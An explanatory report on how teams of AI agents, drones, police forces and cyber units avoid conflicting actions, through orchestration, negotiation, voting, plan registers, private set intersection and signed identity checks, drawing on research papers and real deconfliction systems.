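|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate until they agree | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns the work and checks it | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
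| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs agents that can also message each other | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of failed tasks. Kim and colleagues base the estimate on the tokens in each run's record, and a centre seems to cut this extra work to about a quarter. When they compare failure rates instead, they put the factor at only about 1.1 to 1.3. From the averages in the table, independent teams failed about 18% more often than a single agent, while the other teams failed about as often as a single agent.

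*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a theory of why checking helps. Suppose four agents each do one part of a job, each has a 5% chance of making an error, and one uncaught error ruins the result. The job then fails about 18.5% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). If a central checker catches three-quarters of the errors, the failure rate falls to about 4.9%. Under this theory, a team of *n* agents can fail at most *n* times as often as one agent. Kim and colleagues used at most four agents in their main experiments, so the 17.2 figure that *Biological Motifs* compares with the theory can't be a ratio of failure rates.

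Kim and colleagues also counted coordination failures, which are more relevant to deconfliction. These include misread messages, clashes over who does which task, and agents working from different versions of the facts. The rate was 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised ones and 12.4% in hybrid ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the hybrid rate to complexity, since agents had to deal with both an orchestrator and each other. Independent teams scored zero only because they had no coordination that could fail. These benchmarks mostly test whether a team can complete one job, so they provide only indirect evidence about agents that have separate jobs and damage each other's work.

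Whether a centralised team outperformed a single agent depended on the task. In financial analysis, where agents could research news, company filings and operations separately, teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. In Minecraft planning, where each step depended on the one before, they lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2%. One orchestrator asked separate agents to look up a recipe, check the inventory and craft the item, although a single agent could do this in three turns. On command-line tasks, the closest of the six to running a network, centralised teams solved 27.8% and single agents 34.4%, but each combination had only 20 tasks.

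The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have surpassed. Using a team tended to stop improving results once a single agent could solve about 45% of a set of tasks, so today's stronger models may gain less from working in teams. Deployers will still run many agents at once because they have many jobs to do, and those agents will need deconfliction.

A central coordinator can also spread errors faster. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), false information quickly reached the whole team when it passed through a hub, and spread more slowly when agents exchanged messages directly. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding, because their orchestrator checked the agents' work. An orchestrator that accepts a false report may build it into every agent's instructions. Before relying on an orchestrator, a deployer should send it false reports and see how many it catches.

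### Negotiation over a power grid

Agents can also reach an agreement themselves. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes negotiation as an exchange of offers and counter-offers between agents with conflicting goals. In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (April 2026), Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested three versions of this on a simulated power grid. Their starting situation is much like the one in O-RAN, where an operator runs several control applications that request different settings for the same equipment.

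Each application gets its own language-model agent. The agent uses the application as a tool to calculate the settings it would like and what a compromise would cost. It then proposes a list of settings, one number for each device, without having to reveal its goal or how the application works. No setting reaches a device until the conflict is resolved, which can happen in three ways:

- In bilateral negotiation, the agents exchange offers directly until both accept.
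- In structured mediation, a separate mediator agent collects the offers and proposes compromises.
- In procedural deconfliction, an ordinary program calculates each compromise with a fixed formula.

The formula takes a weighted average of the offers. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two agents' lists of settings and *w*₁ and *w*₂ their weights, the compromise is

*c* = (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂).

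Both weights start at 1. After that, an agent's weight is the distance from its first offer to the last compromise, divided by the distance from its new offer to that compromise. An agent whose new offer is half as far from the compromise as its first offer therefore has a weight of 2.

Poudel and colleagues tested this on a standard model of a local grid, to which they added two diesel generators, two batteries and three solar units. One agent's goal was to keep costs down. At seven in the evening, when grid electricity was expensive, it proposed running both generators at full power and discharging both batteries. The other agent's goal was to keep reserves for an emergency, so it proposed keeping the generators off and charging the batteries.

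The appendix includes the cost agent's first two offers from a mediated negotiation. The last row below applies the fixed formula to the second offer, assuming the reserve agent didn't change its position.

| | Diesel power (megawatts) | Battery power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost agent's first offer | 0.60 | 0.34 discharging |
| Reserve agent's ideal | 0 | 0.34 charging |
| First compromise | 0.30 | 0 |
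| Cost agent's second offer | 0.34 | 0.32 discharging |
| Next compromise | 0.20 | 0.05 discharging |

The cost agent gave up nearly half its diesel power but almost none of its battery power. Measured across all the devices, its distance from the compromise fell from 0.320 to 0.224, so its weight rose to about 1.43. The new compromise uses less diesel, as the reserve agent preferred, but also discharges the batteries a little, as the cost agent preferred. The formula therefore gives more weight to an agent that concedes on what matters less to it. If both agents instead moved straight toward the compromise, the weights would exactly cancel their moves and the compromise would not change.

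Poudel and colleagues ran each method 20 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a limit of ten rounds, and they describe one run of each in detail. The agents that bargained directly agreed after five rounds to leave the generators off and discharge the batteries at 0.099 and 0.136 megawatts. The mediated pair needed nine rounds. The pair using the fixed formula failed to agree because the cost agent kept asking to discharge the batteries and the reserve agent refused to stop charging them. The reserve agent cut its flexibility, a number between 0 and 1, from 0.3 to 0.02. The program then imposed its last compromise, so the grid still had a setting to use.

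The researchers scored each result from 0, the worst outcome for an agent's goal, to 1, the best.

| Method | Average score for cost | Average score for reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Structured mediation | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the first offers | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The researchers also checked whether each result was Pareto efficient, meaning that no other setting would have helped one goal without hurting the other. Direct bargaining reached efficient results, but these varied a lot between runs and often favoured one side. Mediation and the fixed procedure gave less efficient results, but these were more consistent and, in the researchers' judgement, fairer. The averages don't show the fairness problem, because a method that favours different sides in different runs can still look balanced.

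A deployer can usually settle conflicts between its agents itself, which is simpler than making them bargain. If it knows both goals, it can decide how much each one matters and calculate the best setting, as Poudel and colleagues did to find the efficient results. Negotiation is more useful when the deployer can't inspect the applications, perhaps because it bought them from different companies.

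The test covered two agents and one hour of invented demand and prices. Power is also easy to divide, unlike a decision about whether to restart a server. The researchers say their framework can handle non-numerical choices, but they didn't test any. The round limit with a default outcome transfers best to other domains because it prevents agents from bargaining forever.

### Agreement without negotiation

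Bargaining takes time and a working connection, but copies of one model may not need it because they tend to make the same choices. This tendency caused a clash when Anthropic's agents chose the same branch name, but it helps when agents need to agree, for example on which of them should go first.

Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) tested the question in their title, *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, with two to six simulated robots on a grid. Each robot had to reach a different goal, and the team's objective was for the last robot to arrive as early as possible. The robots shared their rankings of the goals once. If several robots picked the same goal, each used its own copy of the model to decide which robot should get it.

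In one example, two robots both want goal G. Robot 1 is three steps from G and five from goal H, while robot 2 is four steps from G and eight from H. The team finishes after eight steps if G goes to robot 1, the closer robot, but after five if G goes to robot 2. Both copies independently assigned G to robot 2.

Across 8,511 conflicts, the robots all named the same winner at the first attempt in 60.6% of cases with Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest rate, and 99.0% with Gemma 4 12B, the highest. Five of the seven models agreed more than 90% of the time, although all were small enough to run locally. When the robots disagreed, they tried once more, and if they disagreed again, the simulation chose at random.

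A fixed rule did nearly as well. When the robot with the lowest number always won, teams using Gemma 4 12B took 14.06 steps on average, compared with 13.78 when the model chose. The best possible average was 13.17. The rule always produces agreement and doesn't require a model, so it may be better when avoiding a clash matters more than a small saving in steps.

Both methods rely on the agents having the same facts. The robots saw the whole map and the same table of distances. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models* (2025), the study that Sinishaw and colleagues built on, found such explicit numbers critical to good assignments. Agents on an unfamiliar network would each know different parts of it. In the experiment, the simulation compared the agents' answers, but without that comparison agents might not find out that they had disagreed.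 Even the random choice requires the agents to use the same draw, or both could conclude that they had won.

### Local rules for small drones

When agents have only a few seconds to avoid each other, each one can follow rules for responding to what it sees nearby. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026) tried to teach such rules to a language model that controls small delivery drones. Their simulator reproduced the airspace over Frisco, Texas, where routes crossed and merged. At each step, a drone could speed up, slow down or hold its speed.

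The researchers first wrote the rules themselves. For example, a drone slows down if another is too close ahead of it. If two drones come dangerously close near a crossing, the faster one accelerates and the slower one decelerates. This keeps them from acting like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. If their speeds are equal, the program picks one at random to accelerate and makes the other decelerate. This random choice isn't really local, because something has to tell both drones the result.

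The researchers used these rules to label more than 38,000 situations with the right action, then trained Qwen-Math-7B, a small model, in two ways. One version learned to imitate the labelled answers. The other tried several answers and received rewards for those that matched the rules. On new situations, the untrained model chose the right action 27% of the time, the version trained by imitation 88%, and the version trained with rewards 53%.

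They then ran ten simulations of each of three traffic layouts. The model controlled ten drones, and the rest followed the written rules. The table gives the average number of near-collisions per simulation and, in brackets, the share of the model's drones that finished without one.

| Layout | Untrained model | Trained by imitation | Trained with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 (12%) | 1.0 (77%) | 1.7 (57%) |
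| B | 3.4 (20%) | 1.9 (62%) | 3.0 (27%) |
| C | 4.0 (5%) | 1.9 (52%) | 2.3 (42%) |

Training helped, but even in the best case almost a quarter of the model's drones had a near-collision. The study also has no comparison in which every drone followed the written rules, so we can't tell whether the language model improved on them. Since the model learned to copy those rules, the rules alone might have been safer and would have been faster.

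Mixed fleets caused further problems. In all three layouts, drones trained with rewards had more near-collisions with rule-following drones than drones trained by imitation did. A deployer that updates only some of its agents could create a similar mix, so it should test the old and new versions together.

Speed was another limit. The model needed about 0.2 seconds to answer for one drone, and the delay grew in proportion to the number of drones it served. With ten drones, the delay would be two seconds, during which a drone flying at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres. Declared flight plans, which the next section covers, can remove many conflicts before takeoff.

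### Voting and passing messages

Agents can vote on decisions that affect the whole group, such as whether to shut down a service they all use. If five agents require three votes for any decision, two incompatible decisions can't both pass, provided that each agent votes only once. If a broken connection splits them into groups of three and two, the group of three can still decide, but the other two have to wait, even if they are sure they're right.

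Voting prevents contradictory decisions more reliably than it prevents wrong ones. If five agents each have a 70% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, it is right only 70% of the time. Copies of one model will often be closer to the second case. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that groups of larger models reached almost total consensus and corrected very few errors, while smaller models stayed more independent. Five matching votes may therefore be weaker evidence than five independent judgments would be.

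In a large swarm, news takes time to pass from neighbour to neighbour. If every agent that has the news tells one new agent in each round, 1,024 agents have it after ten rounds. If they form a chain and the news starts at one end, it takes 1,023 rounds. Until the news reaches them, agents keep acting on the old plan.

Averaging works well when agents pass messages between neighbours. In *Controlling Collectives*, a simulated flock agreed on a direction this way. The average error fell from 2.79 degrees with eight members to 0.34 degrees with 1,024, because the individual errors tended to cancel out. Averaging doesn't help when only one agent should act. If ten agents have to decide which of them restarts a server, their answers have no useful average.

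Many systems without an orchestrator still depend on a central component. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), agents claim work from a common queue and can see what the others are doing. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes up to 128 agents that have no assigned jobs and leave messages in a common store. The group kept working even when each agent was absent from four out of five steps on average, because no agent had to wait for a particular other agent, and returning agents could catch up by reading the store.

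That makes the loss of an agent much less serious, but the agents must still be able to reach the store. They were also only searching for information, so duplicated work broke nothing.

### When agents lose contact

A NATO research group considered both central assignment and negotiation before language-model agents existed. The group, which began work in 2016, designed a software agent to defend the computers in military vehicles. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to organise several such agents. A master agent can make the decisions and command the others, or the agents can form a network of equals that negotiate over tasks and try to maintain a shared picture of the situation. In the second design, agents that are cut off can still protect part of the system, but communication and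 decision-making are more complicated.

In the NATO design, an agent can accept a request, reject it or propose something else. In one example, agent A finds that a service is behaving maliciously and warns agent B, which runs the same service. B may shut the service down at once, finish its current work first, agree on condition that A takes over one of B's tasks, or ignore the warning. The agents then record what they agreed and update their plans. Kott and colleagues left the details of negotiation to later work. Their list of open problems includes how agents recognise friends, how a group adjusts when members join or leave, and how agents can trust each other.

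They also considered what happens when human commanders or a command system can't answer. In their example, an agent finds a suspicious program and asks whether to delete it. If it receives a reply, it checks whether it can carry out the order and reports back. If no reply comes, it decides for itself. The example doesn't specify how long the agent waits, and the agent can't tell whether its question was lost, the answer was lost, or the commander is still thinking. Two agents that lose contact at the same time may each make a reasonable decision and still undo each other's work.

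Replacing a lost master carries a similar risk. In the NATO design, the other agents can be full copies of the master, ready to take over. But if only the connection has failed, the old master may still be giving orders when a copy starts giving its own. Requiring a majority vote before any copy takes over prevents two copies from both becoming master. Agents can recognise the old master's orders as outdated if each new master gets a higher number than the last, as with a fencing token. But an agent that can reach only the old master will still obey it unless the old master's authority expires.

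Any instructions a deployer gives its agents for losing contact have to be compatible across agents. If every agent's fallback is to take over the work of agents it can't reach, a network failure will send them all to the same tasks.

Agents that are still in contact may also disagree because they identify the same object differently. *Lessons in Learning* (2025), a report by Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, describes a hypothetical 2035 encounter in which two armed drones from different manufacturers approach the same vehicle. One identifies it as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier, both with high confidence. Jamming prevents a human from resolving the disagreement. The drones can exchange their conclusions, but this doesn't establish which is right.

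When two drones disagree about a target, they could trust the surveillance drone that first reported a tank, assuming it has the best sensors, or call off the attack if either has doubts. CNAS recommends standards for exchanging messages and for how autonomous systems should behave toward each other, similar to the procedures that human operators learn. A single deployer can more easily give all its agents the same rule. But a rule that lets any agent stop an action also lets one faulty or captured agent stop everything, so the deployer has to decide which actions are dangerous enough to justify that risk.

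## Registering plans and recognising friendly agents

Many disputes between agents would never start if each agent declared its plan and somebody compared the plans before any agent acted. Drone operators already work this way, as do police forces for secret operations. Plans can't cover every encounter, so agents also need a way to recognise each other when they meet unexpectedly.

### How drone operators compare flight plans

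Drone operators call a declared flight plan an operational intent. It consists of one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. Comparing these plans before takeoff is called strategic conflict detection. The International Civil Aviation Organization's description, which appears in CANSO's *Uncrewed operations have arrived* (2024), also includes negotiating over the plans and deciding which has priority.

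Operators file their plans through companies called service suppliers. An industry standard, ASTM's *F3548-21* (2022), covers how the suppliers' systems work together. A check has four steps:

1. The operator gives its supplier the plan.
2. The supplier asks a shared discovery service which other suppliers have plans nearby. The discovery service holds only a rough area and a contact for each plan.
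3. The supplier gets the full plans from those other suppliers and looks for overlaps.
4. If there are none, it registers the new plan, along with the version numbers of all the plans it checked. If one of them has changed in the meantime, the discovery service refuses the registration and the supplier has to check again.

The last step applies optimistic concurrency control, a database method, to airspace. Suppose a medical delivery and a roof inspection use the same part of a city, with distances measured from a depot.

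| | Medical delivery | Roof inspection | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres east | 0 to 6,000 | 2,900 to 3,100 | 2,900 to 3,100 |
| Metres north | 400 to 500 | 300 to 600 | 400 to 500 |
| Height in metres | 60 to 90 | 40 to 70 | 60 to 70 |
| Time | 10:00 to 10:10 | 10:05 to 10:25 | 10:05 to 10:10 |

Two ranges overlap when the later start comes before the earlier end. The plans conflict only if all four ranges overlap, so the lower-priority operator can resolve a conflict by changing just one of them. The inspection drone could stay below 60 metres or start at 10:10.

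The delivery operator could also declare its route in smaller pieces. If it divides the route into five blocks of 1,200 metres and two minutes each, the block above the roof lasts only from 10:04 to 10:06, and the inspection can start at 10:06. But a delivery drone running three minutes late would then be outside its declared plan. The ASTM standard also covers this problem, since it groups conflict detection with a service that monitors how well flights keep to their plans.

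European Union rules require operators to get authorisation for each flight in designated drone airspace, known as U-space. Special operations such as police and medical flights take priority, and flights of equal priority are handled in the order they were requested. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *UFT Final Report* describes tests of the ASTM method with six suppliers between July 2022 and April 2023. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules that would make such checks part of routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight.

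### What a software agent would declare

A deployer could keep a similar register for software agents. Because it runs all the agents itself, it wouldn't need several suppliers or a discovery service, unless it wanted to keep the details of different units apart. *Cyber C2* (2024) describes automated command nodes that plan and carry out cyber operations according to a machine-readable statement of their intent and authority. The nodes also negotiate and deconflict their activities with each other. The deployer could build register entries from the same kind of statement.

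| Drone's flight plan | Software agent's plan |
|---|---|
| Blocks of airspace | Systems, files and accounts that the agent will change, and those it relies on |
| Start and end times | Start time and expiry time |
| Priority | Priority, and who set it |
| Operator's contact details | Instance, task, and a person or orchestrator who can answer for it |
| Version number | Version number |

The distinction between changing something and relying on it matters because two agents can safely read the same file. Two plans conflict when their times overlap and at least one of them changes something that the other changes or relies on.

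For example, one agent plans to change the password of the payroll database between 02:00 and 02:30, and another plans to copy the database to a backup folder between 02:15 and 03:00. The plans conflict because the second agent relies on the password and the two plans overlap for 15 minutes. A register that listed only changes would miss this conflict, since the agents change different things.

The check depends on accurate entries. A drone operator can calculate in advance which airspace the drone will pass through, but the agents in Nikolaev's tests often needed to change parts of the code that their plans had left out. To be safe, an agent could register a whole server, but that would keep other agents away from things it never touches. It is probably better to start with a narrow entry and have the harness check and register each extension before the agent acts on it. That works on a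 company's own systems, but an autonomous cyber agent elsewhere may have no connection for registering extensions.

### How police forces check secret operations

An undercover officer can't publish a plan for a drug purchase, but another police force may be planning to raid the same building. American police deal with this through event deconfliction. Officers enter the time, date and place of an operation in a system that compares them with other entries. According to NCIRC's *Event Deconfliction*, a page from a US resource centre on criminal intelligence, the system immediately alerts the agencies or officers involved if it finds a match. There are three such systems, and each checks its entries against those in the other two.

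In RISSafe, one of these systems, officers can enter an operation themselves or contact a watch centre, where staff monitor the entries, respond to conflicts and notify the parties. The Justice Department's undated leaflet *RISSafe* gives totals of more than 300,000 operations and 100,000 conflicts. In one case, two task forces had planned separate drug purchases in the same apartment building. The totals amount to about one conflict for every three operations, but a conflict here means a match in the system, and many of the officers involved might not have met even without a warning.

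Police can also check whether they are investigating the same target. Chicago HIDTA's *Deconfliction*, from a regional anti-drug programme, describes checks on people, addresses, phone numbers and online accounts, which is closer to what cyber units would need. The system is a "pointer index" that flags an overlap without sharing case information. The drone discovery service similarly helps the parties find each other and leaves the details with them.

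All these systems can find a conflict only if both sides have registered their operations. Some agencies require their officers to use a deconfliction system, according to the commentary in the Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's *Model Law Enforcement Event Deconfliction Act* (2021), a draft law that states can adopt. Where use is optional, the system can miss many conflicts. If each unit independently registers 80% of its operations, for example, the system will find only 64% of the conflicts (0.8 × 0.8).

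Software agents should register their plans more reliably than people do, because a harness can block a task until it has registered the plan. Operations run by people would still be the most likely to go unregistered, especially if those people think the register is less secure than their own files.

RISSafe's staff can see its entries, and so could anyone who broke into such a system. Galois, a software company, raises this risk for police databases and offers a cryptographic method that compares operations without collecting their details in one place.

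### Why hashing doesn't hide a list of targets

Suppose two cyber units want to know whether they are working on any of the same machines. Each has a list of IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on a network, but neither wants to show the other its list.

Hashing does not keep a list of IPv4 addresses secret. It turns each address into a code that looks random, and the same address always gives the same code, so the units could exchange codes and look for matches. Nobody can run the calculation backwards, but a unit can recover the other's entire list by hashing every possible address and looking up the codes it received. IPv4 addresses, the older and still common kind, have 32 binary digits, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, of them. A computer that hashes a billion addresses per second can hash them all in about 4.3 seconds.

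For this reason, staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warn companies not to treat hashed data as anonymous. They cite a 2012 article by Ed Felten, a former FTC chief technologist, who explained that guessing works on phone numbers, IP addresses and Social Security numbers because there are so few of them.

The units could add a secret key to the calculation, which would stop outsiders. But both units need the same key to get matching codes, so either could still work out the other's list. Encrypting the addresses has the same weakness. *Methods for IP Address Encryption and Obfuscation* (Denis, 2026) describes encryption that always turns the same address into the same result, which lets people find duplicates without decrypting them, but anyone with the key can decrypt every address.

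The newer IPv6 addresses have 128 bits, so nobody can try them all. Someone who suspects a particular address can still hash it and check for a match.

### Private set intersection

Private set intersection (PSI) lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. *Private Set Intersection (PSI) and other Private Set Operations (PSO)*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of two people who want to know which contacts they share.

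In one common method, each unit has a secret number, *a* for unit 1 and *b* for unit 2. Unit 1 converts each of its addresses into a number *h* by a public rule, raises *h* to the power *a* and sends the result to unit 2, which raises it to the power *b*. Unit 2 converts its own addresses by the same rule, raises them to the power *b* and sends them to unit 1, which raises them to the power *a*. Since (*h*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*h*ᵇ)ᵃ, an address on both lists ends up as the same number.

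To illustrate with small numbers, suppose the shared address becomes 2, unit 1's secret power is 3, unit 2's is 5, and both units keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Unit 1 sends 2³ = 8, and unit 2 raises it to 8⁵, which leaves 16. Unit 2 sends 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9, and unit 1 raises it to 9³, which also leaves 16, so the units have found a match. In practice the numbers are far too large for anyone to work out the other side's secret power. Without that power, unit 1 can't produce unit 2's codes for all 4.3 billion addresses, so the guessing attack that defeats hashing doesn't work here.

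The parties can choose how much to learn. *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (2014) describes a stricter version that reveals only how many entries match. A unit could use it to check for a conflict before agreeing to discuss particular targets. *Private Set Intersection and other Set Operations in the Third Party Setting* (Yeo and Ying, 2025) describes another arrangement, in which an outside party learns the matches and the units learn nothing. This would suit a deployer that has a supervisor to settle conflicts, because the supervisor could move one unit elsewhere without telling it who else was there.

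PSI is also fast enough for large groups. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) presents a method for institutions to find outside addresses that have connected to several of them, which is often a sign of an attack. Each address defines a secret curve that passes through zero, and each institution sends a central computer one point on the curve. If enough institutions have the same address, the computer can fit a curve through their points and check that it passes through zero, which almost never happens with points from different addresses. With 33 institutions and up to 144,045 addresses each, the check took 170 seconds. The best earlier method would have needed several days.

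These guarantees assume that everyone enters an honest list. Arpaci and colleagues point out that even the stronger versions can't stop a participant from entering false addresses to see which ones match. A deployer can limit this by capping the size of each list. With a cap of 1,000 addresses, testing every IPv4 address would take about 4.3 million checks. The cap doesn't stop a participant from looking for one particular machine, since that takes a single check. A deployer can at least record the checks made by its own units and ask why they made them.

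PSI also finds only exact matches. If two units reach the same machine through different addresses, or if one unit's target depends on the other's, the lists won't match. Units could include the time by combining each address with an hour, so a three-hour operation on one machine becomes three entries. They could also list known dependencies, but longer lists produce more matches that don't matter.

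Galois says it has demonstrated its PSI technology for American defence agencies and suggests using it to deconflict police and military operations, but the company is describing its own product and gives no results from such use. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to use PSI to deconflict cyber operations or AI agents. The mathematics would be the same, so the obstacles are more likely to be the quality of the lists and the need for a connection each time a plan changes.

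### Recognising a friendly agent during an operation

When military aircraft meet unexpectedly, they can use a system called identification friend or foe. One aircraft sends a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft automatically sends the correct reply. Modern versions encrypt both and change the codes over time, so that an enemy can't record a reply and use it later. The system can confirm only that an aircraft is friendly. One that doesn't reply may be hostile, civilian or friendly with faulty equipment. In 1994, the F-15 pilots got no lasting friendly reply from the Black Hawks.

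Software agents can do something similar with digital signatures. The deployer gives each instance a private key for signing messages and publishes the matching public key so that others can check the signatures. A security agent that finds an unfamiliar process can send it a random number. If the process is a friendly agent, it signs the number together with a short statement of what it is doing, such as "instance 17, restarting server 8 for task 311". An intruder can't reuse an old answer because the number is different each time. If it forwards the number to a real friendly agent and presents the answer as its own, the statement will describe a different action from the one the intruder is taking.

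Standards for identifying AI agents are at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., February 2026) describes a possible NIST project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The candidates include SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities; OAuth, in which a program presents a token showing what it may do; and SCIM, which could help an organisation create agents' identities and revoke them across its systems.

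The paper is mostly a list of questions, several of which matter for deconfliction. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should last or change with each task, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how it might convey what it intends to do. They also ask how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. The first stage of the project would cover agents inside organisations, including security agents, and would leave out external agents from untrusted sources. It therefore fits a company's own agents well but doesn't deal with agents on a network that someone else controls.

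Proof of identity could greatly reduce mistaken attacks on friendly agents. In the earlier example, a detector flagged about 100 friendly sessions and ten hostile ones each day. Suppose 95% of the friendly sessions carry valid proof of identity, and one intruder in ten has stolen a valid identity. If the security agent acts only against flagged sessions without proof, it will act against about five friendly sessions and nine hostile ones each day, and one more intruder will get through. That intruder is likely to be among the more capable ones, so proof of identity shouldn't exempt an agent from other checks.

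### How security testers and defenders avoid confusion

Companies already face this problem when they hire people to attack their systems as a test. The defenders often don't know about the test in advance, because the company wants to see whether they notice the attack, so they can't tell at first whether an alert comes from the testers or a real intruder.

The usual solution is to tell a few trusted people about the test. The testers record the time of each action, the machine they acted on and the address they used. When the defenders find something suspicious, they send the same details to a trusted contact, who compares them with the testers' records. If they match, the contact can decide whether to tell the defenders or let the exercise continue. If they don't, the defenders treat the alert as a real attack, and the testers normally stop to stay out of the way.

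The arrangement fails when the person who needs to know isn't on the list. In August 2018 the US Democratic National Committee contacted the FBI about what looked like an attempt to steal login details for its voter database. It was a test on behalf of the party's Michigan branch, which hadn't told the national committee. Two units of the same deployer can be in the same position as these two parts of one party.

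AI agents could use the same method with an automatic lookup in place of the phone call. Every action an agent takes already passes through the harness, so the harness can keep the records without relying on the agent's memory or honesty. A security agent could then check the records before quarantining anything. The lookup has to be quick, and the deployer has to decide in advance what happens if it fails. A sensible default might be to put easily reversible restrictions on an unexplained process, and to shut it down only if the records don't account for it or it is clearly doing damage.

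### When an enemy can read the mark

Any sign that lets friends recognise an agent may also help an enemy find it. During the Second World War, German stations tracked British bombers by triggering the bombers' own identification equipment. A signed reply on the network could also reveal the agent that Kott and colleagues designed for military vehicles, which is supposed to stay hidden while it looks for enemy software.

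One answer is for an agent to stay silent toward strangers by ignoring every query without a valid signature. An enemy could still notice that two programs were exchanging messages, and a captured friendly agent could send valid queries until the deployer revoked its key. Keys that expire after an hour limit the damage, but an agent out of contact for longer than that can't renew its key in time.

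Security testing suggests leaving the mark off and having the agent report its actions to the deployer, which compares the records somewhere safer. This protects the agent better, but two friendly agents that meet while out of contact with the deployer have no safe way to recognise each other.

Someone who steals a register can see where everyone is working, as they could with a map of separate areas. Keeping the details with each unit, as the drone and police systems do in different ways, limits what a thief learns, although even a list of pointers shows where someone is active. Deleting entries when operations end limits the theft to current plans. PSI avoids a shared list entirely.

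An enemy that can write to the register may do more harm than one that can only read it. It could file false plans to keep friendly agents away from the machines it is using. Each entry therefore needs a signature, and the deployer should limit how much any one instance can reserve and for how long.

How much these risks matter depends on where the agents work. On a company's own network, an intruder who learns the names and schedules of the maintenance agents gains something, but usually less than the company gains by preventing its agents from attacking each other. For intelligence work on someone else's network, the risk probably outweighs the benefit. Checking plans privately before the operation looks like the better choice, because it leaves nothing on the target for an enemy to find. But that check can't cover machines the agent discovers during the operation, so the deployer has to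 choose between letting the agent contact the deployer, making it leave those machines alone, and accepting that it may encounter a friendly agent.

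## Collisions with human-run operations, and who decides them

Knowing that a friendly operation is already using a target doesn't settle which operation should give way. In 2008, two parts of the US government knew they wanted different things from the same website, and one of them shut it down over the other's objections.

The CIA and the Saudi government had set up an online forum to uncover terrorist plots in Saudi Arabia. By early 2008, senior US officers believed that people preparing to attack American troops in Iraq were using it too, according to a Washington Post report in Nextgov's *Dismantling of Saudi-CIA Web site illustrates need for clearer cyberwar policies*. When a task force of officials met to decide what to do, the CIA objected to closing the forum, and one official argued that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had no authority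 to close it.

The plan went ahead anyway, according to Gizmodo's *The Department of Defense Covertly Dismantled a Terrorist Message Board*. It also accidentally knocked out some 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. German officials were unhappy about the disruption, as were the Saudis, who had lost a source of intelligence.

The retellings all go back to Ellen Nakashima's report in the Post of 19 March 2010, but they differ on who closed the site. Gizmodo names the NSA, then writes that a Pentagon unit carried out the operation. Brecher (2012), in *Cyberattacks and the Covert Action Statute*, calls it a military cyberattack, and Boston University's *U.S. cyberattacks CIA Web site* and Jihadica's *Spy Forums* also name the military. It probably was the military, and the confusion is understandable because the NSA is part of the Defense Department.

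Jihadica's writer found the lack of coordination between the agencies appalling. The Lexington Institute's *Warfare In Cyberspace Grows Increasingly Complicated*, however, reports that the Departments of Defense, State and Justice, the CIA and the NSA all took part in authorising the operation. This account fits the facts better, since the agencies had coordinated enough to meet but disagreed when they did. A register of plans might have brought them together sooner, but somebody would still have had to choose between their plans.

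Better planning could have reduced some of the damage, such as the loss of the 300 servers. Joseph Wippl, a former CIA officer quoted by Boston University, thought the Americans could also have been more tactful and told the Saudis. The decision didn't surprise him, because he expected the military to sacrifice any secret operation if American lives might be at risk.

A similar dispute soon followed over *Inspire*, an online magazine that an al-Qaeda affiliate was planning. General Keith Alexander, head of the newly formed US Cyber Command, argued that blocking the magazine was legitimate and would help protect troops. According to a press report quoted in emptywheel's *FBI's Hacker-Informants*, the CIA replied that this would expose its sources and methods and disrupt an important source of intelligence.

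### Weighing the gain against the loss

Both disputes required what military planners call a gain/loss assessment, a judgement of whether disrupting a target is worth the intelligence that would be lost. *JP 3-12*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 manual on cyber operations, requires one wherever practicable before any action outside friendly networks that could compromise intelligence collection. Commanders have to compare the operation with other ways of achieving the same objective. According to the manual, the assessment is harder when other government agencies and allied countries are working in the same place.

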